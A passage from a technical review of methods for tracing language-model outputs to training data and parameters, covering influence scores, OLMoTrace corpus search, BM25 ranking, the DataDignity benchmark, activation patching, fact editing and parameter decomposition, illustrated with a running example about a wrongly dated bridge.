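| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deleting random examples did more damage than deleting those that supposedly taught refusal. Doubling the weight of the selected examples should have increased refusals, but both scores fell. Rewriting responses had much larger effects, although on WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply worked almost as well as rewriting selected ones. Rewriting responses to refuse also made the model worse at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous, with a score of 0.252 instead of 0.516.

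The rewriting results don't show that influence scores explain the original behaviour. The scores concern the weight of the existing response, which rewriting replaces. Rewriting an example as a refusal can teach the model to refuse even if the original example did not. Similarly, correcting 1931 to 1934 on a page could change the assistant's answer even if deleting the page would not.

### Regions of a pretraining corpus

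Scores for individual documents may be too noisy to interpret even when averages over many documents are informative. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted web documents from the training corpus of OLMo 3 7B into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category and averaged TrackStar scores for four sets of test questions, covering social reasoning, science reasoning, social science and STEM knowledge. The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours.

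The patterns for the other three tests correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, but the pattern for SocialIQA, the social reasoning test, correlated with them at 0.22 at most. The category with the highest average for SocialIQA combined literature with customer support. The sign of a category's influence can depend on the scoring. That category's average for science reasoning was negative, but became clearly positive under a second calculation that took into account which questions the model got right.

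To test for causation, the researchers used *unlearning*, which is further training that makes a model forget chosen text. They compared forgetting the high-influence documents with forgetting random documents on the same topic:

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy from forgetting high-influence documents |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points |
| STEM knowledge | 0.20 points |
| Social science | 0.17 points |
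| Science reasoning | −0.26 points |

Only the SocialIQA result is convincing. The confidence intervals for STEM knowledge and social science include zero, and the random documents had a larger effect on science reasoning. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining, because it can damage related knowledge or suppress an ability that later returns. The experiment supports a link between broad kinds of text and social reasoning, but doesn't identify individual documents as causes.

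### Judging attribution by its use in pretraining

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it helps developers choose pretraining data. A ranking of documents is useful mainly for the training run that produced it. But if researchers can work out what the influential documents have in common, developers could look for that property in new data without computing influence again.

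The documents that mattered most in the past may not be the best to train on next, because the model may have learned everything it can from them. Text that once had no effect may also become useful after the model has learned more. Human judgments of quality are unreliable too. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments on models with up to 9 billion parameters in which unfiltered web text eventually produced better models than filtered text, once the filtered collection was so small that the models had to train on it repeatedly.

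They separate five questions that need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence estimates | Whether the data will help in later training |
| What explains the contribution? | Reading the data and comparing explanations | Whether the model depends on that pattern |
| Does the pattern predict new results? | Predictions tested on separate evidence | What happens if developers change the data |
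| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | Evidence that links data, internal states and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

The paper reports no new experiments. Its main example is work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language, using a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. The researchers then identified dense clusters of influential tokens, about 2% of the total, and penalised them during training. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a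 tenth of its original level. Penalising tokens chosen with the small model also worked for models with up to a billion parameters.

This is good evidence that attribution can improve a training run when it works at the right level of detail, and it agrees with what Yu and colleagues found about averaging over whole documents. It doesn't yet meet the standard Matlin and colleagues propose. The larger models trained on the same text, so the experiment can't show whether the method finds a property that carries over to a new corpus. A simple classifier for toxic words might work as well with less compute.

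Matlin and colleagues propose a way to test their position. They would use attribution to derive a selection rule from one corpus, then compare it on another corpus with less compute-intensive methods. Each approach would get the same total compute, including any used to discover the rule. If such rules don't outperform the other methods, that would refute their position. Even if they do, the archivist would need separate evidence about the bridge, because a rule can improve training when the explanation behind it is wrong.

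## Searching the training corpus for matching text

With access to the training corpus, the archivist could also search it for the sentence about the bridge. The search takes seconds and shows which documents share wording with the answer, but not whether any of them affected the answer. Gradient-based methods try to estimate that effect.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) describes the first real-time system for matching a model's output to text in its full training corpus of trillions of tokens. The team built it at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data of its OLMo models.

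### How OLMoTrace finds a match

Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so OLMoTrace sorts the corpus in advance. Its index, a *suffix array*, lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the whole corpus were "the old bridge opened", the order would be "bridge opened", "old bridge opened", "opened", "the old bridge opened". Passages that start with the same words are next to each other in the list. Because the list is sorted, a search can halve the remaining range at each step, so it needs only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions.

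OLMoTrace then processes each response as follows:

1. At every token, look up the rest of the response in the index. The corpus almost never contains all of it, but one of the two entries next to where it would belong shares the longest possible opening with it. A single lookup therefore finds the longest match that starts at that token.
2. Discard matches that lie inside longer ones. A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break, and it can't begin or end in the middle of a word.
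3. Multiply the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match, and keep the matches with the smallest products. The number to keep is 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
4. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
5. Merge overlapping matches into one highlight, and rank the documents with BM25, a formula explained below.

Because of the merging, a highlighted passage may not appear whole in any single document, as Liu (2025) notes in *Going beyond open data*.

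For the model OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data. In 98 test conversations, the responses averaged 458 tokens and the search took 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors. GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. The ratings measure how well the topics match, so a page about the right bridge could score 3 even if it gave a different year.

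OLMoTrace started in April 2025 with two sizes of OLMo 2 and the smaller OLMoE. In November 2025 Ai2 extended it to Olmo 3, whose pretraining data contains 5.9 trillion tokens, according to the announcement that Willison (2025) quotes in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. Ai2 has since added Olmo 3.1 models to the Playground, the website where OLMoTrace runs.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses its own version of the search because Ai2 had published only part of the code. It applies the search to Olmo 3 and two other models with public training data, Comma and DFM Decoder. Indexing the Olmo 3 data took 60,000 to 70,000 CPU-hours, and the index is 52 terabytes.

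### A distinctive phrase and a stock phrase

Suppose a model whose training corpus is public answers: "The old bridge opened in 1931 to a parade of forty goats. It is an important part of the town's history." OLMoTrace finds a match in each sentence. The example uses invented numbers and counts each word as one token.

| Match | Product of word frequencies | Documents that contain it |
|---|---|---|
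| "a parade of forty goats" | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 |
| "is an important part of the" | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2,000,000 |

The first match is strong evidence that the model learned the phrase from that page or from a copy that the search missed. Suppose the model would write the phrase with probability 0.2 if it had learned from the page, and 0.000001 otherwise. The phrase is then 200,000 times as likely to appear if the model learned from the page. The second phrase might have a probability of 0.02 with or without any particular one of its two million documents, so it is not evidence for any of them. OLMoTrace would also show only ten of the two million, chosen at random, so a document that had influenced the answer would have a one in 200,000 chance of being shown.

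The product of frequencies separates these two cases only roughly. It shrinks with every added word, so a long stock phrase can look rarer than a short, distinctive one. OLMoTrace also keeps its 5% of matches even if the response contains nothing distinctive. When Willison, a software developer, asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, the output included false claims that he had co-founded one AI company and worked at another. OLMoTrace matched "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about someone else, and none of the documents it showed had anything to do with him.

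Even a distinctive match shows only that the matching words appear in a document. The page about the goats might say that the bridge opened in 1934, so the archivist still has to read the page.

### Presence, memorisation and cause

The archivist might conclude from the goats page that the text was in the corpus, that the model had memorised it, or that it caused this answer, but each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

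An exact match proves that the words were in the corpus, but a search can miss text that is there. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which counts copies of sentences in two public corpora, points out that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to hide a copy. Its count is therefore a minimum, and searches for a 140-word paragraph typically find nothing. A broken index also returns nothing, so the archivist should check that the same search finds a sentence known to be in the corpus.

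Short matches are weak evidence that the model saw a particular text. After Barmina and colleagues removed every test sentence that appeared in full in the training data, the remaining sentences still shared stretches of text with that data, averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens long.

A researcher can test memorisation by giving the model the start of a training document and checking whether it reproduces the next part word for word. When Barmina and colleagues supplied the first 50 tokens of randomly chosen documents, the models reproduced the next 50 in only 1.0% to 2.2% of attempts. Most text in a corpus is therefore either not memorised or not this easy to extract.

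The length of the continuation matters because a model can guess a short one. Barmina and colleagues cite an experiment in which OLMo 2 32B completed passages from inside and outside its training data. It produced the right ten-token endings for outside passages about 24% as often as for training passages. With 50-token endings, it was right for 0.02% of outside passages and 0.74% of training passages, so a correct 50-token ending is much better evidence of memorisation than a correct ten-token one.

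Long copies were also rare when the prompt was an everyday sentence, with fewer than 1% of responses containing a match of 50 tokens or more. With no prompt, Olmo 3 produced such a match 41% of the time, mostly in code and coding exercises. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, so assistants may behave differently.

Even if the model has memorised a text, that text may not have caused a particular answer. If one of the documents retrieved from the town archive also mentions the goats, the model could have copied the phrase from its context. The archivist needs the removal experiments described earlier to test either source's effect. OLMoTrace would also miss a page that affected the answer without sharing any distinctive wording with it. Liu and colleagues regard documents with matching text as likely to be influential, but warn users not to treat them as causes of an answer or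 as citations for it.

One of Ai2's own cases resembles the archivist's. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the wrong date in examples used for later training. Ai2 then removed cutoff dates from the corresponding data for the 32-billion-parameter model. Liu says only that the smaller model may have learned the date from these examples. This explanation is plausible and was reason enough to clean the data. To confirm it, Ai2 would have to retrain the smaller model without the examples and prompt it for its cutoff date again.

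### Ranking documents by shared words

BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and gives rare words more weight. For each query word t, let f be the number of times it occurs in document d. The score is

score(d) = Σ_t IDF(t) × f(k + 1) / [f + k(1 − b + b × length of d / average length)]

IDF, or *inverse document frequency*, is approximately ln(N/n) for a word that occurs in n of the N documents. The constant k limits the benefit of repeating a word, and b controls the penalty for long documents. With k = 1.5 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, ten multiply it by 2.17, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.5.

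Suppose the query is "The old bridge opened in 1931" and the corpus has a million documents. If "1931" occurs in 5,000 of them, its IDF is ln(200) = 5.30. Suppose the other words have IDFs of 3.91 for "bridge", 3.00 for "opened", 2.30 for "old", 0.11 for "in" and 0.01 for "the". Ignoring differences in length, three short documents get these scores:

| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| "The old bridge opened to traffic in 1931" | 14.6 |
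| "The old bridge opened a café in 2015" | 9.3 |
| "Cars first crossed the ageing viaduct the year after 1930" | 0.01 |

In tests by Chang and colleagues, BM25 found passages stating a fact more reliably than TrackStar did, partly because few documents contain the same rare names or numbers.

The third document shows BM25's weakness. It gives the same year as the first, but shares only the word "the" with the query and ranks far below the café document. OLMoTrace wouldn't find this document either, because it uses BM25 only to rank documents that the exact search has already retrieved.

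Exact matching can fail after much smaller changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower, because each new name breaks the match into short pieces that many programs share.

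### DataDignity: finding the source behind a disguise

A search by meaning can find paraphrases, but it can also favour documents on the right topic that don't contain the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a benchmark to test this. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They then trained nine chat models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and several variants of each, and asked five questions per article.

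The most important variants are decoys called *anti-documents*. An anti-document keeps the topic, the name and much of the wording, but deletes or changes the facts needed for the answers. An anti-document about the bridge might describe the granite and the goats without giving the year. Paraphrases that keep the facts count as correct sources.

Li and colleagues also disguised the questions by swapping many of the words for unrelated ones, putting the questions inside a role-play, surrounding them with irrelevant text, or asking them indirectly.

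Their main method is a trained ranker that converts each response and each document into a list of numbers and compares the two lists. Let s be the resulting similarity score. Training minimises

loss = −ln [ e^s(right) / (e^s(right) + Σ e^s(wrong)) ]

where the sum runs over the wrong documents, including anti-documents. If the right document scores 5 and an unrelated one scores 0, the loss is only 0.007, so the ranker has almost nothing left to learn. Adding an anti-document with a score of 4 raises the loss to 0.32. The ranker can lower it only by learning to separate the answer from the topic. Li and colleagues trained it on responses about 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

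*Recall at 10* is the percentage of responses for which at least one correct source appears in the top ten. The table gives averages over the nine models. SteerFuse, a second method from the same paper, needs no such training. It combines text similarity with a comparison of the answer's tokens to the model's internal state when it reads a document.

| Type of question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
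|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words swapped | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The 37.3 is the average of the best results that Li and colleagues got from eleven existing retrieval methods on each of the 45 combinations of model and question type. Any single method chosen in advance would have done worse, so the comparison was demanding for the trained ranker in that respect. But the ranker had been trained on the same kinds of article and decoy as those in the test.

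MinHash was the only one of the eleven methods based on overlap in wording, and its recall was at most 0.1% for the two 8-billion-parameter models. It estimates the share of two texts' combined word sequences that appears in both, so a five-word answer scores low against a long article even if the article contains all five words. BM25 doesn't have this problem and might have done well on plain questions that name the subject of the article, but it was not among the eleven methods.

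The benchmark also measures support rather than cause. The training text apparently included the anti-documents, some of which contain altered facts. If a model took a wrong answer from one of them, the benchmark would still count that document as an incorrect source. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not definitively show causation, and they recommend using the rankings to choose documents for a person to inspect.

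### Tracing errors to scattered words

Sometimes no document contains the model's false statement, because the model has put it together from common associations. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) traces such errors to *subsequences*, which are words that appear in the same order but not necessarily side by side. In one example, a model was continuing a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". It wrote "Elton John", who was not born there. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more probable, presumably because he wrote songs for the film.

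They measure the association between an input subsequence s and an output subsequence o as

Ψ(o, s) = ln [ P(o in output | s in input) / P(o in output) ]

If "1931" appears in 5% of answers overall and in 40% of answers to prompts that contain "old … bridge … open", the association is ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08.

Testing every subsequence of a prompt would take too long. The algorithm first creates 512 variations of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, and records which variations still produce the error. It then scores each token alone and keeps the 20 best. Next, it adds each remaining token to each of those 20 and keeps the 20 best combinations, repeating this step until the subsequences reach the chosen length.

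To check the result, Sun and colleagues placed the chosen words in new inputs and filled the gaps with random tokens or text from other language models. Using half of the original prompt's tokens, they reproduced the error in 46.5% of cases for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the best competing method. For OLMo 7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. GPT-4o had misidentified a paper from its web address as "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". It gave the same title when shown only fragments of the address, even when they were surrounded by gibberish.

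This comparison favours their method because the test measures how often a subsequence reproduces the error, and for a fixed error, the subsequence with the highest Ψ is the one that reproduces it most often. The competing methods are designed to explain one response to one prompt.

OLMo 7B was trained on a public corpus of about 400 million documents. For each pair of trigger and error, Sun and colleagues took the documents that contained the trigger and calculated the share in which the error followed it. If 1,000 documents contain "old … bridge … open" and "1931" follows in 300 of them, the share is 0.30. These shares correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error in the model.

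The correlation supports the idea that models turn common combinations of words into false answers. But the documents can be thousands of tokens long, so some triggers and errors will appear in the same document without being related in meaning. Sun and colleagues also didn't remove the documents and retrain the model, so the result links the error to a pattern in the corpus but doesn't show which pages caused it.

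### When the corpus is secret

The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data. They could still run the search themselves with OLMoTrace, which works for any model whose developer has the full corpus. Outsiders would then have to trust the developer's index and the developer's description of what it covers.

Without the provider's help, researchers can search public text collections. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) describes these collections as a partial substitute for secret training data. A match shows that the text was available online and could have been in the model's training data. Ai2 reports that one group is experimenting with such searches to find where copyrighted books appeared on the web. The group wants to investigate whether a model that reproduces part of a book learned it from a pirated copy or a leaked manuscript.

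An author can also give a model the opening of an unusual text and see whether it continues the text word for word. A long, exact continuation is good evidence that some copy was in the training data, if the text is hard to guess and the system isn't searching the web. If the model fails, the text may still have been in the corpus, because models reproduce little of what they were trained on. *Membership inference* instead uses indirect signs, such as an unusually low loss on the text. Barmina and colleagues note that researchers dispute how reliable this method is for language models.

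None of these methods can show that a page was absent from a secret corpus, count its copies there, or identify which copy the model learned from. The archivist's case is especially hard because the answer is a single year, too short for a continuation test.

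## Tracing an output to parameters

A model's parameters may be public even when its training text is secret, as with Llama and Qwen. A town that uses one of these models could look in the parameters for the source of "1931".

Nearly all the parameters helped produce the answer, because a standard language model passes its hidden states through the weight matrices of every layer to predict each token. It is more useful to ask which parameters someone could change without changing the answer. If the town's developers could alter 98% of the parameters and still get "1931", they could concentrate on the other 2%, unless the altered 98% held a second copy of the same information.

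### Activation patching

Activation patching, which van Dort and Heuss used to study citations, replaces a component's *activations*, the numbers it computes for one input, with those from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome":

1. Run the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
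2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
3. Check how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for the other components.

Suppose the logit of "Rome" is 4 above that of "Paris" on a prompt about the Colosseum and 4 below it on a prompt about the Louvre, a difference of 8. If patching one feed-forward layer lowers the gap on the Colosseum prompt from 4 to 1, the patch has produced 3/8 of the difference between the two prompts.

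The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. The Louvre prompt changes only the landmark, so it won't reveal components that handle English grammar. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would reveal the grammar components instead. Replacing activations with zeros is less precise because it removes all the information they carry.

Because both runs use the same parameters, patching shows where information about the landmark travels in the model but gives only indirect evidence about which parameters link the Colosseum to Rome.

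The direction of the patch matters too. Call the run with the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other "corrupted". Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the results differ when an answer depends on two components, A and B:

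| | Clean activations into the corrupted run | Corrupted activations into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | Patching either one alone does nothing | Patching either one alone breaks the answer |
| A or B is enough | Patching either one alone restores the answer | Patching either one alone does nothing |

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. This can be wrong because, as the first row shows, A can carry essential information even if patching it has no effect until B is patched too.

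The case in the second row can occur in real models because some attention heads act as backups that become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 1.0 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.3.

Restoring a component's output can also restore an answer even when other components did most of the computation. In a toy example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the answer, because that output already reflects what the head did.

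### Interactions between patched components

Researchers often patch components one at a time and combine the results into a description of a *circuit*, a group of components that perform a task together. This assumes that each component's effect stays the same when the others change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time may be unable to test that assumption.

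For example, suppose component A outputs a number a, and component B normally copies it, so that b = a. Both numbers are 0 in the clean run. One theory is that the model's score equals b, and another is that it equals b + a(b − a).

| Patch | a | b | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When the experimenter patches only A, B copies the new value, so the extra term is zero. The term is also zero when the experimenter patches only B, because a is still 0. Patching a single component therefore cannot distinguish the two theories, whatever value is used, but patching both can.

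Kadu and colleagues tested real connections in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Single patches could in principle separate all the theories they considered, which were polynomials of up to third degree, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection had a mean square more than ten times as large when they patched both components as when they patched only one.

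An interaction that single patches can hardly detect may still be small. Kadu and colleagues checked this on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small. After "John and Mary went to the store", the model has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". They changed an early head in the circuit and measured how much this changed a later head's effect on the answer. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so reusing the single-patch result was reasonable here. They call the finding exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

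### The search for stored facts

The best-known early use of patching was to look for the place where a model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which usually made the model lose the answer, and then restored one internal state at a time:

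indirect effect of a state = p("Seattle" with noise and the state restored) − p("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention contributions recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model store facts about a subject, and that attention in later layers carries them to the end of the prompt.

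To test this, they developed ROME, which makes a small change to one feed-forward weight matrix so that the internal signal for "Space Needle" retrieves, for example, "Paris". On a standard set of questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But fine-tuning a single layer achieved 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence for a theory about how the model stores facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the connection with 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where restoring the internal states has the largest effect. But at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between that effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit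 success, and adding the effect of restoring the states as a predictor raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for the low correlation is that ROME worked almost perfectly in nearly every layer tested, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble the patching experiment as closely as possible. The patching results had some predictive value for that task, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using those results to choose the layer.

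Hase and colleagues still consider this kind of patching a reasonable way to study where information appears while a model processes a prompt, but they object to using it to decide which weights to edit. For the same reason, the town's developers might change a middle layer so that the assistant answers "1934" without learning where the wrong year was stored.

### Neurons and training examples can give different explanations

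Since training examples shape the neurons, one might expect attribution to examples and attribution to neurons to give similar explanations of a prediction. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared the two in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, using three models with 125 to 560 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models to check facts, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and to answer common-sense questions.

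One study scored training examples with influence functions and gradient similarity, and scored neurons with a version of Integrated Gradients. To make the results comparable, it also used the neuron scores to rank training examples. An example ranked high if the neurons that mattered for it also mattered for the test question.

Influence functions and gradient similarity shared more than 80% of their top examples. Among the top 10% of examples, the neuron-based ranking overlapped with each of them by less than 20%, and it was usually more varied. For one model on the sentence task, the ten most influential examples for every test question came from a pool of 30, while the neuron-based lists contained 1,776 different examples.

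The two methods could both be right despite the low overlap. To save computation, Yu and colleagues calculated influence from the gradients of the final classification layer alone, while the neuron scores covered the feed-forward layers. A model can also use the same neurons for a training example and a test question even if that example did little to train them.

They tested the neuron scores by switching neurons off. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, switching off the 100 highest-scoring neurons left more than 94% of predictions unchanged. In the other two, it left about two-thirds unchanged. Switching off every feed-forward neuron except the highest-scoring one left 65% to 89% unchanged, but keeping a random neuron instead left about as many unchanged.

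Yu and colleagues suggest that the attention layers hold much of the missing knowledge. Augenstein later said the result contradicts the assumption that feed-forward neurons hold most of a model's knowledge. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion because each task has only a few possible answers. A badly damaged model could keep outputting the same label without using any stored knowledge, but would be much less likely to produce "1931" by accident.

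### Matryoshka Attribution

The components with the highest individual scores don't always work well as a group. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead learns one ordering meant to work for groups of every size. The top ten components should be a good choice if only ten can run normally, and the top hundred if a hundred can. Each group contains all the smaller ones.

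The method starts by giving every component a score of zero, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random budget k, the number of components that may run normally, and a pair of prompts with different answers.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, mixing each component's normal output with its output on the second prompt. A weight of 0.7 means 70% of the normal output and 30% of the other.
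4. Adjust the scores slightly so that the model favours the first prompt's answer more strongly.

The weight of component i is

weight = σ(sᵢ + c)

where sᵢ is its score and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant c is the same for all components, and the algorithm chooses it so that the weights add up to k. With three components, the weights might be:

| Component | Score | Weight when k = 1 | Weight when k = 2 |
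|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

A larger budget raises every weight but leaves their order unchanged. Two earlier methods that also learn weights must be trained separately for each budget, which took about 50 times as much computation in the comparison by Arora and colleagues.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests such rankings of components on four models, using tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It runs the top-ranked components normally, replaces the outputs of the rest, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this while keeping from 0.1% to 100% of the components, then calculates the area under the curve. Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best method.

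That is a large lead, but a higher score doesn't always mean a more accurate explanation. A selection that exactly matched the full model's preference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components often produced a much stronger preference for the right answer than the full model did, presumably because the excluded components had been weakening that preference. The method is also trained to maximise the same preference that the benchmark measures.

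Arora and colleagues also fault the benchmark because large groups of components dominate the score, so they added a measure that gives more weight to small groups and counts only whether the right answer still beats the alternative. Their method did well on that measure too. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear attributions doesn't apply here, because the method learns only an order and directly optimises a goal that the user chooses.

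A single ordering of components can't always give the best set of every size. Suppose component A alone recovers 60% of the model's preference, while B and C recover all of it together but nothing separately. The best single component is A and the best pair is B and C, so an ordering that starts with A can't have the best pair as its first two.

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to individual weights and found that a small share of the changes from fine-tuning can account for a particular behaviour.

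### Writing a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces

All these methods need a list of components to test, and the obvious candidates may be the wrong ones. One neuron can take part in several unrelated calculations, and several attention heads can share one. *Parameter decomposition* looks for better units by writing each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a *rank-one* matrix. It measures how strongly the input points in one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of one output direction, u. The aim is to find pieces such that the model needs only a few of them for any one input.

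For example, let W have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two rank-one pieces:

- A, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)
- B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (2, 0) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) | (6, 2) |

For the input (1, 1), removing B changes all four numbers in W but leaves the output the same. Testing one parameter at a time would not reveal this, because changing any single number changes the output, which makes all four seem to matter.

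W can also be split into its two columns, giving one piece with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). The input (1, 1) needs both pieces, while the input (1, 0) needs only the first. The better split therefore depends on the inputs the model usually receives.

#### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a way to learn the pieces, known as SPD. For every input, small neural networks predict each piece's *causal importance* g, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it). SPD then multiplies the piece by a partly random number

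m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is drawn evenly from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, and a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength. For the input (1, 1) in the example, A has an importance of 1 and B has an importance of 0. If r is 0.3 for B, the rows of the matrix become (2.3, 1.7) and (1.7, 2.3), and the output is still (4, 4).

Training aims to make the pieces add up to the original weights, keep the output the same whatever the random numbers are, and make the importances as low as possible. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but the paper includes no experiments on language models.

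Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD for text and applied it to GPT-2 small, using two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. They found 96 active pieces, three of which were in the first feed-forward layer and responded only to one athlete's name. Suppressing an athlete's pieces made the right sport much less probable, with little effect on other facts. The model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

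Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts come from the first feed-forward layer, much earlier than the middle layers that Meng and colleagues identified. But these pieces might instead help the model recognise the athlete's name, while later layers supply the sport. Suppressing them would have the same effect in either case. The question about golf can't rule this out, because the athlete's name isn't in the prompt.

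#### VPD and the 67-million-parameter model

Random tests can miss pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing either one changes the output by 5, but removing both changes nothing, so both may look unimportant. Setting each piece to a random strength changes the output by only about 1.7 on average. With 100 such pairs, random strengths typically change the output by about 20, while the worst combination changes it by 500.

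*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore added an adversarial test. Its method, VPD, varies the strengths of the unimportant pieces, using gradients to search for the combination that damages the output most, and trains the pieces to limit that damage. It also penalises pieces that the model needs for many inputs, which discourages merging unrelated calculations into one piece.

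The stricter, adversarial test also rules out a trivial solution that reproduces every output without explaining anything about the model. Someone could fit a separate small matrix to reproduce the model's output on each training text, and declare all the other matrices unimportant for that text. This would fail the test because adding the other matrices back would ruin the output.

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each token position, or about 2% of those in use.

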